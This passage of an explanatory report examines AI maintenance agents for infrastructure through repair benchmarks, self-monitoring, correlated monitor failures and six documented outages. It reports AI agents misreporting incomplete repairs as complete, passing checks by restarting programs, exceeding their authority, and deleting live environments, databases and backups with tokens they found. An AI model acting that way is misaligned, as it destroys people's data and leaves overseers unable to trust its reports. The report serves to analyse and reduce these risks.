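| Qi and colleagues | One incident | A plan on the list of valid repairs | 60.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | One database scenario | Recovery within safety constraints | 17.9% |
| Tian and colleagues | About six active faults, 110-second turns | Repair before the fault expired | 2.4% |

The gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from load and time. Kimi K2.5 repaired 40% of problems in the first test and at most 2.3% of faults in the last. The software around the model differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a weak model alone can't explain a gap that large.

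In the test by Clark and colleagues, switching the model behind Stratus from Sonnet 4.6 to Kimi K2.5 halved the share of runs in which it got both the diagnosis and the repair right. Unfamiliar failures had about as large an effect on Claude Code. Safety constraints account for some of the low database scores, but even without them the automated systems fixed only about a fifth of the problems.

A weak check can also raise scores. Clark and colleagues point out that in an older benchmark, ITBench, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect.

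None of these tests measures repairs to power, water or rail equipment. An operator can't undo damage to a transformer the way researchers can reset a database before every attempt. Restarts and rollbacks, common remedies in the software tests, have no equivalent for a cracked rail. Many physical repairs also need a crew, so the agent would decide what to inspect and when, and operators might not know for months whether it was right.

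Agents could do better on physical equipment in some respects, since a pumping station offers fewer possible actions than a cloud platform and often has detailed procedures. The software scores don't show whether they would, and are most relevant to the databases, servers and networks that utilities and railways also run. Of these repair tests, the one with the failing disk comes closest to worn equipment, and the agents in that test never looked beyond the software.

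## How well can the system detect its own errors?

A maintenance agent that repairs 60% of faults would be far more useful if it could detect which repairs had worked. Self-monitoring means a system's checks on its own health, confidence and results. The simplest checks show only that a program is running, while the most thorough ones test a repair under real traffic. Self-monitoring catches many errors, but a check can fail for the same reason as the system it monitors, leaving operators without a warning.

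### Heartbeats and health checks

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If several messages in a row don't arrive, monitoring software raises an alarm or restarts the program. Heartbeats detect crashes and lost connections but not wrong answers, so a failure predictor can send one every 10 seconds while flagging the wrong pumps.

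Engineers have to choose how many missed messages should trigger an alarm. Suppose a network loses 1% of messages at random and the alarm sounds after three losses in a row. A program that sends a message every 10 seconds will cause a false alarm about once in four months, but a fleet of 1,000 such programs will cause about nine a day. Waiting for a fourth missed message reduces the fleet's false alarms to one every 12 days and delays each real alarm by only 10 seconds.

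The system often loses contact with many programs at the same time. One broken network switch can cut off hundreds of them, and restarting them all would turn a network fault into a wider outage.

A health check goes further and has the program do some work, such as running a sample payment through the database. For a learned model, engineers can submit stored sensor readings and compare the model's output with the known answer. This would reveal a corrupted file or the wrong model version, but a handful of stored cases can't replace a full regression suite. Health checks can also report faults in sound equipment, and during Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 they took working servers out of service.

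### Built-in tests and the F-35

A built-in test sends a known signal through a component and checks the response. The F-35 fighter has an unusually long public record of this kind of self-diagnosis under repeated software updates. The aircraft generates fault codes in flight, and a ground system called ALIS uses them to manage maintenance. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told the aviation publication AIN (2015) that it expected "negligible" false codes once the next versions of the aircraft's software, Block 3i and 3F, arrived with new ALIS software.

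The US Defense Department's operational test office, DOT&E, published these figures in its report for the 2017 fiscal year. They cover the three months ending in February 2017.

| Measure | Requirement | Block 2B software | Block 3F software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures correctly detected | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | None set | 14 | 33 |

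Detection came close to its target, but false alarms were about 50 to 70 times as frequent as the requirement allowed. Both measures had improved since mid-2015, when aircraft with Block 2 software had detected 73% of detectable failures and flown 0.60 hours between false alarms. The figures for the Block 3 software of the time were 85% and 0.18 hours.

The 2017 data were preliminary, and the Block 3F figures come from only 430 flight hours, which implies about 13 valid maintenance events. The true number of false alarms was probably higher than reported. Test control room staff could tell a pilot to disregard a false warning, which might then go unreported. In 2015, maintenance supervisors could cancel a code they recognised as false without adding it to the statistics.

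The programme's main remedy was software that filtered out known false codes and the duplicate codes that a single failure can generate. DOT&E predicted that the filter would help but not enough to meet the requirement. DOT&E later reported, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter*, that many false alarms still led to unnecessary work orders after years of refining the filters. This is evidence about automated self-monitoring rather than learned models, because DOT&E describes fault codes, built-in tests and filters, although Gizmodo calls ALIS an AI system.

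Updates also damaged the monitoring. In 2017, after four sites moved to a new version of ALIS, a Marine Corps squadron discovered that the new version was not properly tracking the remaining life of engine parts. The squadron suspended flying, and the programme stopped the rollout. Laboratory tests had missed the problem partly because squadrons used ALIS in ways the testers had not.

Two monitors can also give conflicting results without showing which one is wrong. One ALIS application listed aircraft as unfit for missions because of their fault codes, while another listed the same aircraft as fit. Testers first reported this in December 2012, and DOT&E still listed it as a problem five years later.

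Separating fixes from new functions may reduce such regressions. In its report for fiscal 2016, DOT&E noted that ALIS releases combining the two had tended to add new problems while fixing old ones, so the programme began issuing fix-only updates. DOT&E (2024) found a similar problem in the aircraft's own software, where new versions often destabilised functions that had worked in earlier ones.

### Stated confidence

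Many models give a confidence with each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, engineers group past answers by stated confidence and compare each group with what actually happened:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

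Suppose a model gives 600 diagnoses with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a system's stated confidence is useful. At Lenovo, OpsAgent was right on 97% of routine incidents and 54% of the rest, or 84% overall. If it had stated 84% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated across all incidents, but engineers could not have used that confidence to tell which diagnoses were wrong. Operators should check calibration separately for routine and unusual faults.

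Drift can also make a calibrated model overconfident. In the pump example, if sound and failing pumps are equally common, a calibrated model gives a 12% chance of failure at a reading of 4, the average for sound pumps. If the new bearing material then lowers the average for failing pumps from 6 to 5, the true chance at that reading rises to 38%, but the model still gives 12%.

Recalibrating the model requires a fair number of confirmed outcomes, but a repair often hides what would have happened without it. Even with 100 confirmed answers given with 90% confidence, the share that is right will commonly vary by about 3 points by chance, so a small loss of calibration would be hard to notice.

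With a language model, an operator can instead run the same diagnosis several times and count how often the answers agree. This identifies when the model is guessing, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. When the disk failed intermittently in the test by Clark and colleagues, two agents wrongly blamed the application in every run, so their perfect agreement would have looked like high confidence.

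### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can give a confident answer about equipment unlike anything in its training data. To guard against this, engineers add a detector that measures how much each new input differs from the training examples.

The detector has to consider readings together. Suppose load and vibration usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If *x* and *y* are the number of standard deviations by which load and vibration differ from their averages, a standard measure of distance is

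*d* = √[(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

where *ρ* is the correlation. A pump with both readings 1.5 above average has a distance of 1.5, which is unremarkable. A pump with vibration 1.5 above average and load 1.5 below has a distance of 6.7. Neither reading would trigger an alarm alone, but a pump that shakes hard under a light load is unusual and may be failing.

Like input monitoring for drift, this method can miss a change in what a reading means and raise alarms about harmless changes.

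An agent that reads logs and error messages has a harder time detecting unfamiliar cases, because a new fault can produce familiar symptoms. The failing disk probably misled the agents this way, since the visible errors came from the application. An operator could require the agent to find a similar confirmed incident before acting, but similar symptoms would not prove that the cause was the same.

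### Declining to act

Confidence scores and novelty detectors prevent damage only if the system stops when they give a warning. Suppose a correct automatic repair saves an amount *B* compared with calling an engineer, and a wrong one costs an extra *H*. If *p* is the chance that the repair is right, acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a correct repair saves $1,000 and a wrong one costs $19,000, the agent should act only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. An agent that states 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time would go ahead with the repair and lose the operator an average of $1,000 each time.

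Declining to act works best if the system can recognise the cases it handles badly. Suppose an agent as accurate as OpsAgent receives 10,000 incidents and acts only on the 7,000 that are routine. It makes about 210 errors and leaves the other 3,000 incidents to engineers. If it mistakes a tenth of the unusual incidents for routine ones and acts on them too, it makes about 138 more errors, an increase of about two thirds.

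Few tests measure how well AI agents detect their own errors. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 other tests of AI agents in software operations and finds only one, ORCA-bench, that fully grades cases in which the agent should change nothing. According to the paper, the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. The paper also cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with incomplete instructions exceeded their authority in 56% to 68% of runs.

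Stopping is also risky, because an overload can spread while an agent waits for an engineer. Operators therefore need to decide in advance what the equipment should do in the meantime. For example, the agent could reduce the load without attempting a full repair.

### Checking a repair under load

The most direct way to find out whether a repair worked is to measure the service afterwards. *Incident-Arena* tested how well agents do this, using 20 tasks in three working applications: a workplace chat service, a business management system and an online shop. Fu and colleagues ran ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level, or 3,000 trials in total. Each agent had an hour and decided for itself when to declare the repair complete.

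A program then scored the repair without an AI judge. It sent fresh traffic through the service for three minutes and measured errors, delays and completed requests. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, to see whether the repair lasted. The agent failed if it had damaged data or changed anything it didn't have permission to change. Before the trials, the researchers confirmed that a correct repair passed each task and that doing nothing failed.

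The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 59% of its trials, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. Even when agents carried out every action in the reference repair, they passed only 59% of trials (966 of 1,638). Of the 672 failed trials, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered, and 329 failed a safety check.

Sometimes the service needed more time to restart or work through a queue. More often, the agent had removed the cause but left behind damage such as duplicate records or a backlog, and the service stayed outside its limits throughout the scoring period. The agent had to notice and clear that damage, because waiting longer would not have been enough.

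Many of the safety failures came from changes that spoiled a good repair. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

Agents were even worse at recognising incomplete repairs. In the tasks with more than one fault, 595 trials included only part of the reference repair. The agents declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

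More checking did not reliably help. Among trials with a full repair, 63% passed when the agent made fewer than five further checks and 52% when it made nine or more. Agents that declared success within two minutes of the repair passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% when they took ten minutes or more. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because the faster agents also did better on 11 of the 12 tasks that allowed a comparison.

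Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify the repair under load and then leave it alone. This is sensible, but the figures don't prove that stopping sooner would raise the pass rate. An agent that can see the service is still unhealthy has more reason to keep working, so the slow trials may include more repairs that were already going badly.

More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The uncertainty range for this change runs from a 4.8-point drop to a 13.8-point gain, so the true effect could be zero.

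A small side experiment shows how a single check can mislead. In one task, a hidden process reintroduced the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database in the brief interval before the fault returned. Repeating the check at irregular intervals would help, because if the service works half the time, five independent checks have only a 3% chance of all succeeding.

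The main results have several limits:

- Thirteen of the 20 tasks used the chat service, and one used the shop.
- The types of fault differed between applications, so the test can't separate the effect of one from the other.
- The agents had no clock they could consult, which may have made it harder to judge how long to wait.
- The paper gives 1,948 failures in one place, but its table of passes implies 1,861.

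None of this undermines the finding that agents often declared success too soon, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A check under load also misses anything that doesn't happen while it runs. A three-minute test can't reveal a slow memory leak or a fault that appears only during the Monday peak. For equipment such as pumps, a convincing test might take days. The operator should run the test long enough to include the condition that triggered the original failure. The agent can report that it has finished its work, but separate software should decide whether the repair succeeded and when to close the incident.

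### A second model as reviewer

Some operators have another model review an agent's plan before the agent acts. The reviewer can catch a missing step or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it needs direct access to the logs and sensors to catch an error that depends on evidence the agent left out.

Fu and colleagues also had four models examine the trials for signs that agents had tried to pass the checks without properly repairing the service. On the 2,272 trials that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as suspicious or worse, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. These two models put only 44% of the trials in the same category. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 agreed on 89%, but that may be because similar models share the same standards. The researchers had no complete set of correct answers, so nobody knows which model was most accurate.

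A model used as a reviewer may also refuse to answer. Opus 5.5 declined to score 696 of the 3,000 trials. An operator that uses a hosted model as a safety check needs a rule for handling repairs that get no review.

Asking the agent to review its own work is cheaper, but self-correction can turn right answers into wrong ones. If a share *a* of first answers are right, the review corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *k* of the right ones, the final accuracy is

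*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a system is 90% accurate and its self-review corrects 30% of its errors, the review lowers overall accuracy when it spoils more than 3.3% of right answers. For a system that is 99% accurate, with the same correction rate, that limit falls to 0.3%. Self-correction is therefore more likely to harm a system that is already highly accurate than a weaker one.

The repair trials suggest that this risk is real. After carrying out the full reference repair, agents passed 53% of the 931 trials in which they made further changes and 70% of the 638 in which they made none. As with the slow trials, some of the gap may come from repairs that were already going wrong.

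An agent is more likely to correct its own errors when it gets new evidence. In the test by Clark and colleagues, some agents recovered from a wrong diagnosis because they saw that the failure persisted. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning has the same facts and weights as before, so it may repeat the mistake.

### When the monitor fails with the system

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and a monitor misses 10% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, 0.2% of actions are wrong and go unnoticed. But if 30% of the errors have a cause that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, such as a faulty sensor that the agent and monitor both use, the share rises to 0.74%. The monitor misses all of those errors, which are 0.6% of actions, and a tenth of the other errors, which adds 0.14%.

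In general, if a share *e* of actions are wrong, a share *b* of those errors also blind the monitor, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest, the unnoticed share is

*e*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*]

| Errors that also blind the monitor | Other errors missed | Unnoticed errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 74 |
| 30% | 1% | 61 |
| 10% | 10% | 38 |

Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors reduces the total only from 74 to 61. Cutting the shared causes from 30% to 10% reduces it to 38. An operator in this position would therefore gain more from a different kind of monitor than from a better version of the same one.

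Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. According to a summary by Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version ran on a million test cases. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

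Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the program they had tested. Supporters of the voting method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Voting can still reduce failures when errors overlap, but operators can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

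Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that pairs of models often chose the same answer even when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. An operator that switches to a more accurate reviewer may therefore make it somewhat less independent of the model it checks.

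*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the questions, which implies an average of about 61%. Some of this agreement may come from questions where the answer key was wrong and the models were right.

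A majority vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average.

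These percentages come from exam-style questions, so they won't transfer directly to maintenance agents, which have logs and measurements to work from. Shared evidence can also make the problem worse. If an agent and its reviewer both rely on the same outdated network map, they can reach the same wrong conclusion even if their models have nothing in common.

An update can make the agent and the reviewer fail together, even if their errors were previously unrelated. If both use the same hosted model, a single change by the supplier could make the agent worse at diagnosing a fault and the reviewer worse at noticing the misdiagnosis. Operators can reduce this risk by updating the two at different times and testing the new agent against the old reviewer.

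A monitor that works differently from the agent and its reviewer also helps. A pressure gauge with a fixed limit can show that a pump is still failing, whatever they conclude, though it can't be used to check whether the diagnosis is sensible. The gauge needs to be separate from the sensors the agent uses, or a single faulty reading could cause errors in both the diagnosis and the check.

Operators can estimate how many errors get past the monitor by auditing a random sample of the actions it approved. In the example, 1,000 approved actions would contain about two errors if the monitor failed independently, and about seven if 30% of errors also stopped the monitor from detecting them. Testing the monitor with planted errors is quicker, but it tends to underestimate how many the monitor misses, because testers can plant only the kinds of errors they already know about.

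## What has gone wrong in live systems?

Outages in live systems provide evidence that tests with planted errors can't provide. Six incidents between October 2025 and November 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Two involved AI agents, and one involved a data file for a machine-learning model. The other three had no known AI involvement, so they are evidence about updates, automation and human maintenance rather than AI maintenance systems.

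### Microsoft 365, November 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service, and to other Microsoft 365 programs. The fix contained a fault that, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, could cause lock contention, in which work stalls because many tasks are waiting for the same resource.

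The fix passed Microsoft's load tests and a staged rollout lasting several weeks, then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explains that the tests used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

More cores mean more tasks competing for the same lock, so testing on weak hardware, normally the cautious choice, can miss delays that occur on larger machines. For example, if each task needs the lock for 2% of its running time, the lock can keep up with at most 50 cores. A 64-core machine could therefore reach a limit that a 16-core test machine never would.

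Three conditions coincided on 12 November: Teams traffic had switched from a separate gateway to the one serving Exchange about 15 hours earlier, nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was at its peak. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating limits. The company attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue from the day before.

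A simplified example shows why all three were needed. Suppose 100 servers together carry 60 units of traffic at peak, and Teams adds 9. Each server should be able to carry 1 unit, but the fault makes it stall above 0.75 units.

| Situation at peak | Traffic | Working servers | Load per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 14 servers out of service | 60 | 86 | 0.70 |
| Teams traffic added | 69 | 100 | 0.69 |
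| Both | 69 | 86 | 0.80 |

Only the last row exceeds the limit. When one server stalls, the other 85 carry 0.81 units each, and every further stall adds to the load on those still running. Once 18 have stalled, the rest carry more than 1 unit each, so they would be overloaded even without the fault.

Users lost service at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was too many unavailable servers, not a spike in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of the final report. The two are easy to confuse because both increase the load on each working server.

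Meanwhile, Microsoft's traffic software was directing users away from the stalled servers, as it often does when individual machines fail. The extra traffic overloaded the remaining servers, and in less than two hours over 80% were unresponsive. Lamanna's 80% figure appears to cover the whole fleet, but El Cronista reports it for North America. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem, which Lamanna did not describe, stopped them from working.

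Recovery was slow because restarted servers stalled again under the waiting traffic. In the simplified example, if engineers had repaired ten servers and returned only those to service, each would have received 6.9 units of traffic. To avoid another stall, the engineers would have had to return at least 69 servers together or hold back some of the traffic.

Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. In some cases they worked on more than half a region at once.

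Exchange was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. Microsoft doubled the time Exchange keeps retrying a message, to 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reported that no email was lost. But the technology site Neowin, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), says the final report acknowledges that some messages never arrived.

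Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

### Amazon's cloud, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address system, and AWS uses automation to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records current. On the night of 19 October 2025, that automation deleted every address in the main record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

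The fault did not come from one bad release. In a later conference talk, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said that the original design was correct, but the working system had gradually departed from it in small details. Kazuya transcribed the talk with software in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

The automated tests passed because the fault depended on such unusual timing that, in Howard's words, a test might run a million times without producing it. Mathematical models can check every possible order of events, but AWS had them only for other parts of DynamoDB. A model of the original design would have shown no fault, so engineers would have had to update it with each later change to catch this one.

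To keep updates going if a machine failed, AWS ran three copies of a program called the Enactor. Each copy fetched the latest plan, which listed the addresses to use, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and installed it. The outage began like this:

1. One Enactor failed several times in a row to get the lock that would let it make changes, and fell far behind.
2. Another Enactor installed a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
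3. The delayed Enactor installed its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age before the delay and did not check again.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, leaving DynamoDB's address record empty.
5. Each later update tried to save the current plan for a possible rollback. There was no current plan to save, so every update failed.

An empty record doesn't produce an error in DNS, so a program that requested DynamoDB's address got a valid reply containing no addresses. Monitoring detected the effects, and hundreds of alarms went off in the responsible team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but staff needed 15 minutes to find it among the others. They identified the DNS problem 50 minutes after the outage began.

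The Enactors could not repair the record, and many of the team's repair tools needed a working Enactor. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but two other automated systems then had problems.

One AWS system managed the physical servers on which customers rent computing power. It had lost its leases, which are time-limited records of control, on many of those servers, and it tried to renew them all at once. If, for example, it could renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expired after 10 minutes, it could clear a queue of 10,000, but in a queue of 50,000 most attempts would expire and rejoin the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted the managing machines to empty their queues.

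The other system ran health checks on load balancers, which spread requests across servers. AWS was putting new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. Automation removed the equipment from service after each failure and restored it after each pass. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the failover, and the connection errors cleared.

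The event lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS kept its DNS automation off until it had a fix, which it installed in every region by 28 October.

AWS's account of the outage describes conventional automation and does not name AI as a cause. Engineers used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to investigate afterwards. It identified a failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so that failure was an effect of the outage. Howard said the assistant still saved time by narrowing the search.

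### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model reads a regularly updated file of the traits, or features, it uses to make this estimate. This is a security product, but AI maintenance models also depend on data files.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make its queries more secure and reliable. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to read, so under the new permissions it also returned duplicate entries from a second one (Cloudflare, 2025).

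Engineers were rolling out the permissions gradually, but the feature file went to every machine on the network soon after each update. The staged rollout therefore limited how many database machines had the change, but not how many customers a bad file could reach.

To control memory use, the traffic software accepted at most 200 features. The normal file had about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 120 features would have been within the limit, so the number of features must have more than tripled. When a file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software crashed instead of continuing with the previous file.

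The system built a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query reached a part of the database that already had the change. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers' first errors, but the pattern looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, failed at the same time by coincidence. Engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37.

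During those two hours, automation kept building and distributing files. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed things down by using a lot of processing power to add detail to each error.

Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so those with rules against bots blocked many genuine visitors. A maintenance model could also produce wrong results without raising an error, and a heartbeat check would not detect this because it only confirms that the system is running.

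At 14:24, engineers stopped new files from going out. They then installed an old one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare decided that in future it would check its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

AI was involved only indirectly. The file and the software that loaded it caused the outage. The same fault, not anything the model had learned, produced the wrong bot scores.

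### US air traffic control, November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide after routine human maintenance disrupted its communications network. The contractor, L3Harris, was replacing an old copper connection with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress preliminary findings nearly three weeks later, FedScoop reported in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had tried to install a new device at the site on 21 October, but failed and suspended the work. He had difficulty again when he returned on 13 November. He didn't know that a fault in the fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through".

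L3Harris says it had spent years testing the network's equipment. According to MeriTalk, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told reporters that technicians had done the same job thousands of times without this problem. But few of those jobs can have involved a faulty new line, so they offered little assurance about this one, and the failed attempt in October was a more specific warning.

After the installation, messages flooded the network over the backup copper line. L3Harris puts more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. This could fit Bedford's account, since the forced installation may have exposed the incompatibility, but the investigation had not settled the matter.

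The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio and radar feeds became unreliable. The problem affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

The routers' broadcasting function kept the flood going. L3Harris isolated the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA turned off the function on the routers responsible and about 60 similar ones. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Neither Bedford nor L3Harris attributed any part of the failure to AI.

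### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour disruption. *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* (Landymore) summarises the newspaper's report.

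AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers had not asked for approval. The agent also had the same permissions as a human operator. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that in two recent outages, engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue on its own, and called the results "entirely foreseeable". If the employee is right, Kiro was working as a maintenance agent, although Amazon sells it as a coding tool.

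TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released its internal report. The public therefore has no detailed account of what monitoring detected or how staff restored the service.

Amazon denies that AI was at fault. It blames an engineer's overly broad permissions, says Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track spending, in one of 39 regions.

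Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", although it had earlier told the *Financial Times* that "both instances" were user error. The two statements are compatible if the other incident affected a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mainly about blame. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and the sources accept that the permissions were too broad. Both conditions were necessary for the disruption. If an agent has excessive permissions in one session out of 100, and chooses a destructive action in one out of 1,000, a disruption will occur about once in 100,000 sessions. Halving either rate would halve the risk. An engineer could also delete an environment, so an operator choosing between engineers and AI agents needs to know how often each does so. Amazon said only that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes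 with AI tools.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, said an AI agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. This case relies on his account, as reported in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. According to Crane, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting the database, using an access token it had found elsewhere in the system.

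Very little prevented the agent from deleting the data. Crane said the token had no restrictions, and the deletion command required no confirmation and gave no warning that the data was live. The agent's written safety rules were only instructions, and Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing."

Nothing in his account suggests that monitoring intervened, and nine seconds would have been too little time for a person to respond. The company restored a partial backup, so some older copy must have survived, but significant gaps remained.

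When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the mistake. Crane also had an interest in blaming his suppliers, though his point about the unrestricted token would apply to any program or person that used it.

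### How the cases compare

| Incident | Change | Trigger | What automation did | Main disruption | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Server fix, four months earlier | More traffic, less capacity | Moved the overload to other servers | 23 h 50 min | None, according to Microsoft |
| AWS, October | Gradual changes to DNS software | One program fell behind | Deleted addresses, then removed sound servers | About 14 h 30 min | None reported in the cause |
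| Cloudflare | Database permissions | Query returned duplicates | Sent a bad file to every machine | About 3 h | File for a learned model |
| FAA | Router installation | Faulty fibre line | Flooded the network with messages | About 4 h 45 min | None reported |
| Kiro | Agent's change to a live system | Agent deleted the environment | Agent acted without a second approval | 13 h, according to the *Financial Times* | Agent involved; Amazon denies AI was at fault |
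| PocketOS | Agent's routine task | Credential mismatch | Agent deleted data and backups | Some data still missing | Agent made the deletion, according to the founder |

The three cloud companies noticed trouble long before they understood it. Cloudflare's test detected the failure in three minutes, but engineers took over two hours to be confident of the cause. AWS took 50 minutes and Microsoft three hours. Another alarm would have helped little. Howard warned against adding an alarm after every outage, because the new alarms make the useful ones harder to notice in the next large failure.

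Rollback was also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Cloudflare restored an old file fairly easily once engineers knew which file was bad. At Microsoft, the faulty change was too old to undo with the normal tools. At AWS, the record meant to make rollback possible prevented the system from recovering. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the data.

The evidence is weakest for the AI cases. Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare published detailed technical accounts, while the Kiro and PocketOS stories rely on anonymous employees, a company defending its product and a founder who had lost his data. Six well-known incidents also can't show whether AI agents cause more or fewer outages than engineers do, because nobody has counted the changes that each group made safely.

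### Do safety mechanisms cause the largest failures?

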